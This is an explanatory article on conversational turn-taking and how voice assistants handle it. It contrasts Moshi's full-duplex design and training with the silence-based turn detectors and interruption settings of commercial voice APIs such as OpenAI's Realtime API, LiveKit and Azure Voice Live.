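# Full-duplex turn-taking in Moshi and what it tells us about production voice assistants

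## Turn-taking in conversation and three ways to build it into a voice assistant

Turn-taking is how people in a conversation settle who speaks and when. A voice assistant needs some version of it too, because replying too early cuts the user off and replying too late leaves an awkward silence. Many assistants leave the timing to separate software that waits for the user to stop talking. Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai, instead listens and speaks at the same time, and a single neural network produces both the words and their timing. Moshi is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Researchers can therefore look inside it to study how it handles interruptions and overlapping speech, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial assistant. How much researchers can learn about commercial assistants from Moshi depends on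 how those assistants work.

Suppose a traveler calls a booking assistant. The traveler says "I need a train to Lyon on," pauses for a second, and continues, "on Friday, with a bike." The assistant says "mhm" during the word "Friday." A fifth of a second after the traveler finishes, the assistant starts to list the morning trains. It has reached the 7:10 train when the traveler says "No, after nine." They both talk for half a second, and then the assistant stops.

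The traveler's second of silence is a *pause*, a silence with the same speaker on both sides. The fifth of a second before the assistant's list is a *gap*, a silence between two different speakers. *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations* (Heldner and Edlund, 2010) makes the same distinction. The "mhm" is a *backchannel*, a short acknowledgement that does not claim the turn. "No, after nine" is an *interruption*, also called barge-in, because the traveler begins while the assistant is talking and wants the turn. *Overlap* is any stretch in which both parties speak, whatever the intention. This call has two overlaps, one during the "mhm" and one at the start of the interruption.

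A pause and a gap sound identical while they last. If a speaker says "a train to Lyon on" and then goes silent for half a second, the silence alone doesn't show who will speak next. A human listener would wait because the sentence is plainly unfinished.

### How people time their turns

The modern study of turn-taking goes back to *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), by Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson. In recordings of natural conversation, they observed that people almost always talk one at a time. Overlaps are common but brief, and most changes of speaker come with a slight gap, a slight overlap or neither. In their model, a turn consists of units such as phrases or sentences, and the speaker may change at each point where a unit could end. If the current speaker has selected the next one, for instance by asking someone a question, that person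 should talk. Otherwise the first to start gets the turn, and if nobody starts, the current speaker may continue.

Heldner and Edlund later measured the intervals between speakers in Dutch conversations and in Scottish English and Swedish recordings of pairs working on a map puzzle. In all three sets, the most common interval was a gap of about 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) compared ten languages and found that speakers of all ten tended to avoid overlap and keep silences short. The average gap in each language was within 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) tabulates figures from that comparison, which range from 7 milliseconds for Japanese, the fastest,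 to 468 for Danish, the slowest.

Those are typical values, not constants. The ten-language comparison covered only answers to yes/no questions, and it counted nods and audible in-breaths as the start of an answer, which shortens the gaps. *Overrated gaps* (2022) raises a more basic problem. Researchers often treat each continuous stretch of speech in a transcript as a turn, but many of these stretches are only a word or two long, and speakers often continue their own earlier point instead of responding to the other person. The gap between two stretches is therefore not always the time someone took to reply.

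Overlap takes up little of a conversation but is common when the speaker changes. Levinson and Torreira analyzed 38 hours of English telephone calls and found that both people were speaking 3.8% of the time. But 30.1% of the changes of speaker involved some overlap, and Heldner and Edlund's figure for their recordings was about 40%. These overlaps are short, with a median of 205 milliseconds in the telephone calls. Few of them seem to be attempts to compete for the turn. When Levinson and Torreira checked 200 overlaps by hand, 73% involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement. If people talked to an assistant the way they talk to each other on the phone, an assistant that fell silent at every sound from the user would often stop for a "yeah" that meant "go on."

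Gaps of 200 milliseconds are surprisingly short given how long it takes to prepare speech. In laboratory experiments, people typically need 600 to 800 milliseconds to name a drawing of a common object, according to Meyer's *Timing in Conversation* (2023). The usual explanation is that listeners work out where a turn is heading, prepare their answer while the other person is still talking, and hold it until the end is near. Researchers disagree about how much of the final timing depends on prediction. Heldner and Edlund pointed out that 41% to 45% of the intervals they measured exceeded 200 milliseconds, about the fastest a person can respond aloud to a signal, so reaction could account for a good share of speaker changes. Levinson and Torreira replied that people need about 200 milliseconds to recognize a silence and about 350 more to choose between even two prepared responses. Most replies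 come sooner than the total of about 550 milliseconds. They objected less to the idea that people react to the melody of the last syllables.

The two sides differ little for someone building an assistant, since neither thinks silence alone is enough to tell when a turn has ended. Heldner and Edlund tested the half-second silence threshold that many speech systems used at the time. In the Scottish recordings, 47.5% of the gaps and 56.0% of the pauses exceeded it. Pauses were also more common than gaps, and the counts imply that about 61% of the silences longer than half a second were pauses. Waiting a full second would mostly make the assistant slower, since about 60% of the silences that long were also pauses. In some of these pauses, the other person could politely have spoken but chose not to, so a reply would not always have been an intrusion.

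People can also read meaning into a slow reply. Levinson and Torreira cite experiments in which listeners took a gap of 600 milliseconds or more as a sign that an unwelcome answer was coming. In one recorded call, a man asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers "probably not" himself. Pauses are also a problem in conversations with robots. In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, Skantze and Irfan (2025) blame simple silence-based methods for both unnatural pauses and interruptions.

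### Three kinds of system

The oldest of the three designs still in use is the *cascade*, a pipeline in which speech recognition turns the user's audio into text, a text model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. A separate *turn detector* decides when the reply should begin by judging from silence, sound or words whether the user has finished. It often relies on voice activity detection (VAD), a component that marks which stretches of audio contain speech. The assistant stops speaking when the synthesizer reaches the end of the text, or earlier if the surrounding software detects the user's voice and cuts the playback. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang et al., 2025) calls the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks but lists three drawbacks. Running several systems in series adds delay, errors compound from one system to the next, and the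 text leaves out the speaker's tone of voice.

A *turn-based speech model* replaces the chain with one model that takes in audio and produces audio. This saves time and keeps tone of voice available, but the model still starts a reply only when a turn detector signals that the user has finished. OpenAI describes its Advanced Voice Mode this way in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) and concedes that, because the detection relied on silence, a brief pause or background noise could be mistaken for the end of a turn. With a half-second threshold, such an assistant would have answered the traveler after "a train to Lyon on." Much as in a cascade, the reply runs to its end unless software outside the model cancels it.

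A *full-duplex model* takes in the user's audio continuously, even while it produces its own. At every time step it outputs either speech or silence, so its output determines when it starts and stops speaking. In Moshi a time step, called a frame, lasts 80 milliseconds. The system doesn't need a component that detects the end of the user's turn, and the model can output "mhm" in the middle of the user's sentence. OpenAI says GPT-Live, its full-duplex family released in July 2026, likewise decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

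Chen and Yu (2025), in *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue*, sort full-duplex systems by where the coordination comes from. In "engineered synchronization," designers add a controller that tracks the state of the conversation and determines who should speak. In "learned synchronization," the model learns timing from training on two-sided audio, as Moshi does. The division is useful, but the engineered controllers are not always separate from the model. Some are trained parts of the network, such as one in MinMo that uses the model's internal representations to determine when to yield the turn. Others are outside the model, as in VITA-1.5, which runs two copies of its model and swaps their roles when it detects an interruption.

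To trace a behavior to its cause, we need to distinguish the model from its scaffolding. *Scaffolding* here means everything outside the model's weights that decides or alters when the assistant speaks, stops or is heard. Examples include a separate turn detector, the code that cuts playback, and an audio filter that removes the assistant's own voice from the microphone signal. Full-duplex products have scaffolding too. For example, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-Live can end a conversation while the model is speaking. So if a full-duplex assistant suddenly goes quiet, the model may not have caused the silence.

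### What it would mean for a finding to carry over

A finding about Moshi can carry over to another system in the sense that both show the same outward behavior. For example, both might fall silent within half a second of an interruption, or both might talk over a user who pauses to think. Anyone who can record a conversation with the other system can check this.

It can also carry over in the sense that the other model contains the same information. Each layer of a neural network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to read a particular fact from them. In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) connected two copies of Moshi so that each received the other's speech, and trained probes on the activations. When the speaking copy reached a break in its speech,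 probes on either copy's activations could predict better than chance whether it would continue or the other copy would take over.

Or a finding about Moshi can carry over to another model in that the same intervention has the same effect. Riera and colleagues also lowered the score of PAD, a token that Moshi emits while it is silent, which made the model more likely to speak. The corresponding claim about another model would be that making its silence less likely, by whatever means its design allows, makes it speak sooner and more often.

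A finding can hold in one of these senses and fail in another. For example, a cascade can go quiet as promptly as Moshi when the user says "wait," even though its text model never receives the user's voice, because the playback code stops the speech. The cascade then behaves like Moshi, but the account of what happens inside Moshi doesn't apply to it.

A probe might well predict the end of a turn in a turn-based speech model too, since the model processes the same falling pitch and completed sentences that could help a probe on Moshi. But if an outside detector decides when the reply begins, that information doesn't affect the timing, and changing the activations won't make the assistant start any earlier. Even in Moshi, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and an intervention is needed to show that the network uses it.

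An intervention that works on Moshi may fail on another full-duplex model simply because that model has no PAD token. Or the model may respond to the equivalent change exactly as Moshi does, but the scaffolding mutes the extra speech before the user hears it. An intervention can also work on a model whose ordinary behavior differs from Moshi's. For example, a company might train its model not to say "mhm," and a suitable change to the activations might still make the model say it again.

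Outsiders can usually test only the behavior of a closed product, because probing or changing activations requires access to the running network. The experiments by Riera and colleagues are also limited, because both speakers were copies of Moshi. The researchers leave tests with other full-duplex models and with human partners to future work.

Both turn-based and full-duplex products are in use in 2026, sometimes under the same name. When OpenAI made GPT-Live the default for ChatGPT Voice in July, it let some users keep using the turn-based Advanced Voice Mode and the older Standard Voice Mode, which is a cascade. Whether a finding about Moshi applies therefore depends on the product. If two people complain that ChatGPT cut them off, a silence timer may have caused one interruption and a full-duplex model the other. Experiments on Moshi's network are far more relevant to the second case.

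## How Moshi listens and speaks at once

In Moshi, a backchannel, a reply and a stop after an interruption are all just different contents for the same 80-millisecond frames of sound.

*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the model, gives enough detail to follow one of these frames through the system. It also describes the recordings from which Moshi learned its timing.

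### Turning sound into tokens

A language model predicts the next item in a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. Sound is harder to divide into tokens than text, so Kyutai built Mimi, a neural network that compresses audio into tokens and turns tokens back into audio. Mimi receives 24,000 audio samples per second and converts each 80-millisecond frame of 1,920 samples into eight tokens, each from a list of 2,048. That comes to 12.5 frames and 100 tokens per second.

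Kyutai trained the first of the eight tokens to match the output of WavLM, an existing speech model, so this *semantic token* mostly reflects the words. The other seven, the *acoustic tokens*, carry finer details of the sound. The Mimi codec uses only audio that has already arrived, since waiting for later audio would slow the conversation down.

The user and Moshi each get their own eight audio tokens per frame. Moshi also has a stream of text tokens for its own words, which makes 17 parallel streams. If W stands for the text, A for Moshi's audio and U for the user's audio, then the model's data at step s is

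V(s) = [ W(s), A₁(s), A₂…A₈(s − 1), U₁(s), U₂…U₈(s − 1) ]

The "s − 1" means that the acoustic tokens run one frame behind the semantic ones. Défossez and colleagues found that this delay improved the speech. They transcribed the generated speech and used a separate language model to score the text, where a lower score is better. The score fell from 4.36 with no delay to 4.12 with one frame of delay, and a second frame lowered it only to 4.09.

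Moshi has no text stream for the user. Its developers thought transcribing the user in real time would be difficult, and it would have brought back the separate speech recognizer they wanted to avoid. Moshi gets all its information about the user's words and tone from the audio tokens.

### One frame, step by step

Two networks process the streams. The *Temporal Transformer* is the large one. It started as Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters that Kyutai trained first, and it keeps track of the conversation over time. The *Depth Transformer* is much smaller and fills in the tokens within a single frame. In a live conversation, each step goes as follows:

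1. Mimi converts the latest 80 milliseconds from the microphone into eight tokens, which go into the user's streams.
2. The model combines the 17 tokens of the previous step into one vector. The Temporal Transformer processes it along with the earlier steps, up to about four minutes' worth, and outputs a summary of the conversation so far.
3. From this summary, the model calculates a probability for every possible text token and picks one at random according to those probabilities.
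4. The Depth Transformer then picks Moshi's eight audio tokens one after another. Each choice depends on the summary and on the tokens already picked in this step, including the text token.
5. Mimi turns the latest complete set of eight audio tokens into 80 milliseconds of sound.

The division of labor makes real-time speech practical. A single network that processed each audio token in a separate step would need 100 steps per second for one speaker. The Temporal Transformer needs only 12.5, and Kyutai (2024) reported that Moshi is light enough to run in real time on one L4, a data-center graphics processor, or on an M3 MacBook Pro.

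During training, Moshi also had to predict the user's eight audio tokens. In a live conversation, the software ignores that prediction and uses the tokens from the microphone. Offline, researchers can keep the prediction so that Moshi generates both sides of a conversation.

Learning to predict the user's speech may also have helped Moshi's timing. The next 80 milliseconds of someone's speech are easier to predict if you know whether the person is about to stop, so training would reward the network for detecting the cues that come before the end of a turn, much as human listeners seem to. This is a plausible guess, since Défossez and colleagues didn't train a version without user prediction for comparison.

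### Words, PAD and EPAD

Kyutai added the text stream, which it calls the *Inner Monologue*, mainly to improve what Moshi says. On a spoken version of the Web Questions test, Moshi answered 26.6% of questions correctly with the text stream and 9.2% without it. The text stream also shows researchers unusually clearly when Moshi is about to speak.

To build Moshi's text stream, the developers transcribed the training audio with word timings and put each word's text at the frame where the word begins. A spoken word usually lasts several frames but needs only one or two text tokens, so they filled the remaining frames with *PAD* tokens. In the frame before the next word, they placed an *EPAD* token to mark the end of the padding, unless the previous word's text already occupied that frame.

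PAD can appear while Moshi is speaking as well as while it is silent. It makes up about 65% of the text tokens in English conversation, and many of those come in the middle of a word. A long run of PADs, however, means Moshi is quiet. EPAD usually comes before each word, so the start of a turn is marked by an EPAD that follows a long run of PADs.

Défossez and colleagues say that EPAD isn't strictly necessary but helps the model by splitting one decision into two, first whether to end the padding and then which word to produce.

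This also explains why a programmer can make Moshi talk. If the software replaces the model's chosen token with an EPAD, Moshi starts speaking immediately. A word always followed an EPAD in the training data, so the model gives words a high probability, and the audio follows the text. In their question-answering tests, the developers inserted an EPAD after each question to trigger an answer, so the scores measure Moshi's knowledge and not its ability to time a reply. Riera and colleagues influenced the same choice without forcing it, by lowering the score of PAD.

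### An interruption in ten frames

Suppose the assistant is Moshi, and the traveler interrupts the list of trains while it is saying "the seven-ten from platform four." The table gives an invented example of what the streams might hold over 800 milliseconds, ignoring the one-frame delay of the acoustic tokens.

| Frame | User's audio (8 tokens) | Moshi's text (1 token) | Moshi's audio (8 tokens) |
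|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | background noise | EPAD | end of "ten" |
| 2 | background noise | "from" | "from" |
| 3 | "No" | PAD | "from" |
| 4 | "No" | EPAD | end of "from" |
| 5 | "No" | "platform" | "platform" |
| 6 | "after" | PAD | "platform" |
| 7 | "after" | PAD | "platform" |
| 8 | "after" | PAD | end of "platform" |
| 9 | "nine" | PAD | near-silence |
| 10 | "nine" | PAD | near-silence |

The traveler starts to speak in frame 3. Each step uses only tokens from earlier steps, so the traveler's "No" can't affect what Moshi does until frame 4. Here Moshi begins one more word anyway. To continue, it would produce an EPAD around frame 8 and then the word "four." Instead it produces another PAD, and its audio fades into near-silence. The two voices overlap for 480 milliseconds, from frame 3 through frame 8.

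None of the 17 streams has a token for "interrupted" or "end of turn." The traveler's words stay in the user's streams, so Moshi can use "after nine" in its next reply even though it talked over part of the phrase.

If the traveler had said "mhm" in frame 3, Moshi should have gone on to "four." The format is the same in both cases, so whether Moshi stops for a sound or keeps talking through it depends only on the probabilities it learned in training.

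### Where the timing came from

The first of Moshi's four audio training stages taught it little about taking turns. Kyutai used 7 million hours of audio, mostly English speech, with all the speakers mixed into a single audio stream and all their words in the text stream. The model could learn from this how people sound and how one speaker follows another, but it wasn't trained to take the part of one speaker.

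In the second stage, the developers simulated two-sided audio from the same recordings, using a program to work out who was speaking when. They picked one speaker at random to play Moshi's part and put everyone else into the other stream. Défossez and colleagues point out that speech in the two streams never overlapped, and that each stream was completely silent, without even background noise, when no one in it was talking.

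Moshi was first trained on real overlapping speech in the third stage, which used Fisher, a collection of 2,000 hours of telephone calls between strangers who had been given a topic to discuss. Each person's voice is on a separate channel, so the interruptions and backchannels are intact. The developers again chose one of the two people at random as Moshi, so the model was learning to act like an ordinary person on the phone, who interrupts, hesitates and changes the subject.

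The last stage of training turned Moshi into an assistant. Helium generated scripts of conversations between Moshi and a user, and a text-to-speech model converted them into more than 20,000 hours of two-sided audio. The prompts covered timing as well as content. One included the instructions "Use some backchanneling. Use short turns." Another, for role-playing scenes, specified "a lot of backchanneling."

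A script doesn't specify how long silences should last, so the text-to-speech model set their length by generating PAD and EPAD tokens between the words it received. Kyutai had fine-tuned that model on 170 hours of conversation with each speaker on a separate channel. Much of the timing in Moshi's final training therefore came from a model imitating human timing.

The final stage, which used synthetic dialogue, was also much longer than the stage that used real telephone calls. Multiplying batch size by the number of training steps gives about 81,000 hours of synthetic dialogue, compared with about 6,700 hours of Fisher telephone audio, or three passes through that collection. Moshi could have lost some of what it had learned from the calls, but the paper includes no comparison of its turn-taking before and after the final stage.

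Judging by the sample scripts in the paper's appendix, another possible weakness is that most backchannels come from the user. In a script about the football player Danny Amendola, the user says "okay" and "yeah" while Moshi keeps describing his career. Examples like this would teach Moshi to keep talking when a user acknowledges it, but give it less practice in saying "mhm" to the user.

### How fast and how human the result is

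Moshi's latency is 160 milliseconds in theory. The system needs 80 milliseconds to collect a frame of audio, and the delay of the acoustic tokens adds another 80. In practice, latency is about 200 milliseconds on an L4 GPU, according to the README for Kyutai's *Moshi* code.

Défossez and colleagues compare Moshi's theoretical latency with the average gap of about 230 milliseconds between human speakers in ten languages. The human figure is how long people actually waited before answering, while Moshi's is the minimum time it needs to react to a sound. Moshi can still wait two seconds before replying, or start before the user has finished.

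The conversations that Moshi generated by playing both parts provide a better comparison. The developers gave it 1,000 ten-second openings from Fisher, had it continue each one 32 times, and added up the speech, pauses, gaps and overlap. They did this at three settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At a low temperature, it sticks more closely to the likeliest ones. The figures below are in seconds per minute of conversation.

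| Conversation | Speech | Pauses | Gaps | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, temperature 0.8 | 35.1 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| Moshi, temperature 0.9 | 44.7 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Moshi, temperature 1.0 | 50.8 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| People in the Fisher calls | 51.1 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

At a temperature of 1.0, Moshi's total silence and overlapping speech are close to those of the real callers. At 0.8, it is silent more than twice as long as at 1.0 and overlaps less than a third as much. This is probably because PAD is the most common text token, so a lower temperature, which favors common tokens, also favors silence.

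Moshi's timing was most human at a sampling temperature of 1.0, but its wording was less natural than at 0.9. The text at 1.0 was considerably harder for a separate language model to predict than transcripts of real calls, with a perplexity of 79.3 against 59.6. At 0.9, perplexity was closer to the human level, at 56.7, but the gaps were almost twice as long as in the real calls.

These totals also don't show where the silences and overlaps occurred. Two conversations can each contain four seconds of overlap per minute, one from backchannels and the other from people cutting each other off. Both speakers were also Moshi, so each was responding to a partner with the same habits, whereas a real user may pause for longer or speak more quietly.

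### What remains outside the weights

Temperature is one of several things that can change Moshi's turn-taking without changing the model. The example code for Kyutai's *Moshi* package sets it to 0.8 for audio and 0.7 for text. If the pattern in the generated conversations holds with real users, these settings will make Moshi quieter than a temperature of 1.0 would. Two research groups using different temperatures could therefore report different gaps for the same weights.

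Echo is another problem. When Moshi plays through a loudspeaker, the microphone can feed its voice back into the user's streams, and the model could respond as if the user had interrupted. Kyutai's web client removes some of the echo, and Docs.rs' *moshi 0.5.1*, the documentation for the Rust version, recommends that client partly for this reason. The command-line client in the Python package has no echo cancellation.

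Training also gives Moshi some protection against echo. In 30% of the examples in the last training stage, the developers added a faint copy of Moshi's speech to the user's audio, delayed by 100 to 500 milliseconds. They also varied the user's volume and added background noise. If Moshi stops talking for no apparent reason, it may be because the client failed to remove the echo, the model failed to ignore it, or both.

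Moshi's delay also depends on the hardware and the connection. If a computer needs more than 80 milliseconds to process a frame, Moshi falls further behind with each one. The web client skips frames to catch up, while the command-line client lets the delay grow. Kyutai also offers a tunnel for reaching a distant server, which can add up to 500 milliseconds from Europe, more than twice Moshi's usual latency. A user would experience this as a slow reply.

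The start of a recording can make a difference. Kyutai's *moshika rl seamless* page describes adding three seconds of silence before the input audio for experiments with a later fine-tuned version.

Moshi still has very little scaffolding compared with a commercial product. According to Kyutai's *Model Card for Moshi*, the model can't use tools and is for research only. It therefore never has to fill the wait for a tool's result, as a product that looks up train times does.

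### PersonaPlex: the same design, different behavior

PersonaPlex, which NVIDIA released in January 2026, makes it possible to separate the effects of Moshi's design from those of its training. It starts from the weights of Moshiko, the male-voiced version of Moshi, and keeps Mimi, both Transformers and the parallel streams. Its model card lists the network architecture as "Moshi."

*PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) mainly adds a prompt to Moshi that sets the assistant's voice and role, using the existing streams. Before the conversation starts, the system puts a short voice sample into the assistant's audio streams, with PADs in the text stream. It then puts a written description of the role into the text stream while the assistant's audio stays silent. During both steps, a steady 440 Hz tone replaces the user's audio. The model then continues in the same voice and role.

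NVIDIA also changed how heavily different tokens count in training and fine-tuned the model on new conversations. The version tested in the main part of the paper used 2,250 hours of synthetic dialogue, mostly customer service. The text-to-speech program for some of it could voice only one speaker at a time, so the researchers joined the turns themselves, adding silence between some and overlapping others to simulate interruptions. For the public release, they added 1,217 hours of real calls from the Fisher corpus.

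Roy and colleagues tested these models and Moshi on Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of recorded situations played to a voice model. In the pause tests, the model should wait for the speaker to continue. Moshi took the turn in 98.5% of the synthetic pauses and 98.0% of the pauses from real conversations. The first PersonaPlex did so in 58.4% and 66.2%, respectively, and the released version in 35.8% and 43.1%. The released version also produced backchannels far more often than Moshi, which almost never did.

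*NVIDIA PersonaPlex*, the project page by Roy, Raiman and colleagues, credits the Fisher calls for the released model's natural speech patterns. That is plausible, but the release also used different synthetic voices and a different program for some of the speech, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the calls. Moshi had been trained on Fisher too. One difference is that PersonaPlex learned from the real calls and the synthetic dialogue in the same stage, whereas Moshi's training ended with synthetic dialogue alone.

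In the benchmark, Moshi nearly always started talking when the other speaker paused. This would have been hard to predict from the Moshi paper, in which Moshi generated both sides of a telephone call and left about as much time in pauses as people do.

A system's design is a better guide to what it can't do than to how it will behave. For example, *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (2022) included a cascade whose conversations contained no overlap. Training on interruptions would not change that if the pipeline generates only one speaker at a time. Moshi's design removes this limit and sets a minimum delay of 160 milliseconds. The same architecture can still produce a system that listens patiently or one that starts talking at every pause.

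*A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) likewise separates where a system makes its turn-taking decisions from which situations it can handle, such as backchannels, hesitations and speech from a third person. Moshi's design leaves handling a third person's speech entirely to training, because sound from a television or another person in the room enters the same streams as the user's voice.

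The same caution applies to GPT-Live. A full-duplex design allows the model to wait when the traveler pauses after "a train to Lyon on," but only a test can show whether it does.

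## How turn-based voice products detect turns and interruptions

Vendors publish many of their turn detectors' settings and default values, so a developer can often predict from the documentation alone whether a turn-based assistant will interrupt a traveler who pauses after "a train to Lyon on." The documentation is good evidence of what the software does once it detects speech or silence, but not of how reliably it detects them.

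OpenAI's Realtime API is a service for building voice applications on the company's turn-based speech models. The application on the user's side, called the *client*, sends audio to OpenAI's *server*, where the model runs. The two also exchange short messages called events.

### Detecting the end of a turn

The default turn detector, `server_vad`, ends the user's turn after a fixed amount of silence. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes three settings, and OpenAI's API reference gives their defaults:

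- *Threshold* (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) sets how loud a sound must be to count as speech. A higher value helps in a noisy room but may miss a quiet speaker.
- *Prefix padding* (300 milliseconds) is the amount of audio from before the detected start of speech that the server passes on. It protects the first syllable and has no effect on when the reply begins.
- *Silence duration* (500 milliseconds) is how long the user must be quiet before the turn ends.

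With these values, the server requests a reply during the traveler's one-second pause. When the traveler continues with "on Friday," the server treats it as an interruption. A developer could prevent this by raising the silence duration to 1,200 milliseconds, but every other reply would then come 700 milliseconds later.

The alternative, `semantic_vad`, adds a classifier that estimates from the user's words whether they have finished. It waits longer after a trailing "ummm..." than after a definite statement. A setting called *eagerness* limits the wait to 2 seconds at high, 4 at medium (the default) and 8 at low. This detector would probably wait after "a train to Lyon on," but if the traveler had paused after "Lyon," the request would have looked finished.

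LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection* illustrates the same problem with a customer who orders "one large pizza", pauses, and may then add a garlic bread. The words before the pause are the same whether or not the customer continues, but the pitch and rhythm can differ. LiveKit, which makes a framework for building voice agents, therefore trained a turn detector that works directly on audio. One part of the network converts the speech into a form that a language model can process, and another tracks its timing and intonation. A final module combines the two to estimate whether the turn is over.

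In LiveKit's tests, this detector wrongly cut users off at a rate of 9.9% with a delay budget of 300 milliseconds and 4.5% with 600. A competing detector, Deepgram Flux, had rates of 12.9% and 9.9%. LiveKit considers the problem solved for agents built on its framework, which seems optimistic given its detector's error rate at 300 milliseconds. The company designed the benchmark itself, but has released the test and the recordings so that others can check the results.

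### How the silence setting limits response time

With a silence-based detector, the response time is roughly

response time = silence duration + time for the model to produce its first sound + network delay

Suppose the model needs 300 milliseconds and the network adds 100. These two numbers are invented for illustration, but the silence duration is OpenAI's default:

500 + 300 + 100 = 900 milliseconds

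A model twice as fast would reduce the total to 750 milliseconds. Even if the model took no time at all, the total would be 600 milliseconds, three times the most common gap between human speakers. Cutting the silence duration to 200 milliseconds would save more time than doubling the model's speed, but the assistant would answer during many more of the user's pauses.

Other systems also have a minimum wait. In the LiveKit forum thread *High latency of Turn detection*, a reply attributes most of a measured 600-millisecond delay to the framework's default minimum wait of 500 milliseconds. Pipecat, an open-source framework for voice agents, has a silence-based option that waits at least 800 milliseconds. Pipecat's *User turn strategies* divides this into 200 milliseconds for the VAD to report silence and 600 in which the user may resume speaking.

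Developers can shorten the delay by running the text model during the wait. By default, LiveKit lets the model start on a reply before the detector confirms the end of the turn, and discards the reply if the user continues. The agent still can't start speaking until the wait is over. If the wait and the text model each take 300 milliseconds and speech synthesis takes 150, the overlap could cut the total from 750 to 450 milliseconds.

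A learned detector makes the wait variable. LiveKit's *Turn handling options* lists a default range of 0.3 to 2.5 seconds for its audio detector. An optional "dynamic" mode also adjusts the wait using a running average of the pauses in the current conversation. In this mode, an assistant might start to wait longer during a call with a slow speaker, even though the language model hasn't changed.

### One interruption, event by event

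Suppose the booking assistant runs on the Realtime API and is four seconds into a twelve-second list of trains when the traveler says "No, after nine." OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes what should happen next:

1. The server detects speech and sends the client a `speech_started` event.
2. If the `interrupt_response` setting is on, as it is by default, the server cancels the reply.
3. The client stops playback and notes that it has played 4,000 milliseconds of the reply.
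4. The client sends that number to the server, which removes the rest of the reply from the conversation record. This is called *truncation*.
5. After the traveler has been silent for 500 milliseconds, the server sends a `speech_stopped` event and adds the traveler's speech to the record. If `create_response` is on, it also requests a new reply.

The speech model makes none of these decisions. A cough that the VAD classifies as speech would trigger the first four steps, just as "No, after nine" does.

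The type of connection determines whether the server or the client carries out steps 3 and 4. Over WebRTC, which browsers use for live audio, or SIP, which many phone systems use, the server tracks playback and truncates the record. Over a WebSocket, a more general kind of connection, the client must carry out both steps. If the client's developer leaves out step 3, the assistant keeps talking after the server has cancelled the reply, so the same model with the same settings could stop promptly in a browser but talk over people in an app.

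A developer can also turn `interrupt_response` off so that the assistant finishes its list. If `create_response` is off as well, the server reports when the user starts and stops speaking but responds only when the application requests a reply.

### Why the record needs truncating

Cancelling the reply isn't enough, because the server generates audio faster than the client plays it. The difference is several times, according to Pydantic's *Turns and interruptions*, a guide to a Python library that connects to several voice services. The model has usually finished generating a reply by the time a user speaks over it. At four times playback speed, the server would have completed the twelve-second list in three seconds, before the traveler said anything.

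Without truncation, the record contains the whole list, including trains the traveler never heard, such as a 9:40. The model generates its next reply as if it had already offered that train. The reply might include "as I mentioned, the 9:40 takes bikes," or it might leave out the 9:40 and suggest a later train. If the traveler asks "what was the last one?", the model would name the last train on the list instead of the last one the traveler heard. The error would come from the inaccurate record, even though it would look like a failure of the model's memory.

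Services differ in how they record what the user heard before an interruption. OpenAI's server can't match the transcript to the audio precisely, so truncation removes the text of the unplayed part but doesn't supply an exact transcript of what the user heard. The speech synthesis service described in Deepgram's *Interruption handling* returns the exact words spoken before the cut, which a cascade can add to the text model's record.

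After an interruption, Google's Live API, its equivalent of the Realtime API, keeps in its record whatever the server had already sent to the client, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*. That could include audio still in the client's queue, so the record may contain a few words the user never heard. The server also discards pending tool calls, so an interruption can cancel a timetable search as well as the spoken reply.

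Moshi largely avoids this problem because it generates speech frame by frame and doesn't build up seconds of unplayed audio. When a turn-based assistant repeats or skips something after an interruption, the cause may therefore be one that experiments on Moshi would not reveal.

### The same model with different defaults

Microsoft's Azure Voice Live can run OpenAI's gpt-realtime model, but its documentation, as of April 2026, lists `interrupt_response` as off by default. OpenAI's own service has it on by default. With default settings, an assistant using the same model could stop when the user says "No, after nine" on OpenAI's service but read out the rest of the list on Azure.

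Azure has a separate setting for automatic truncation, which is also off by default. If a developer turns on interruptions but forgets truncation, the assistant stops on time but may respond as if the user had heard every train listed, unless the client corrects the conversation history.

The table shows the main defaults in five systems.

| System | What normally ends the user's turn | Default wait | User speaks during a reply |
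|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime API | Silence | 0.5 s | Reply stops |
| Google Live API | Silence | About 0.8 s | Reply stops |
| Microsoft Azure Voice Live | VAD, optionally with a model that detects the end of an utterance | Up to 1 s with that model | Reply continues |
| LiveKit | Audio turn detector | 0.3 to 2.5 s | Reply stops, unless a filter classifies the speech as a backchannel |
| Pipecat | Turn detection model plus a transcript | Varies with the speech recognizer | Reply stops |

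Alibaba's service for its Qwen speech models closely resembles OpenAI's. Alibaba Cloud's *WebSocket interaction flow* lists `server_vad` as the default mode and uses the same names as OpenAI for the events that mark the start and end of speech. The service also has a manual mode in which the client decides when the turn ends, for example when the user releases a button.

But a product may not use its vendor's defaults. Google recommends a silence duration of 500 to 800 milliseconds and warns that 100 to 200 splits sentences at natural pauses, yet the sample code in the same guide sets it to 100. A developer who copied the sample could get an assistant that constantly cuts people off, and blame the model instead of the setting.

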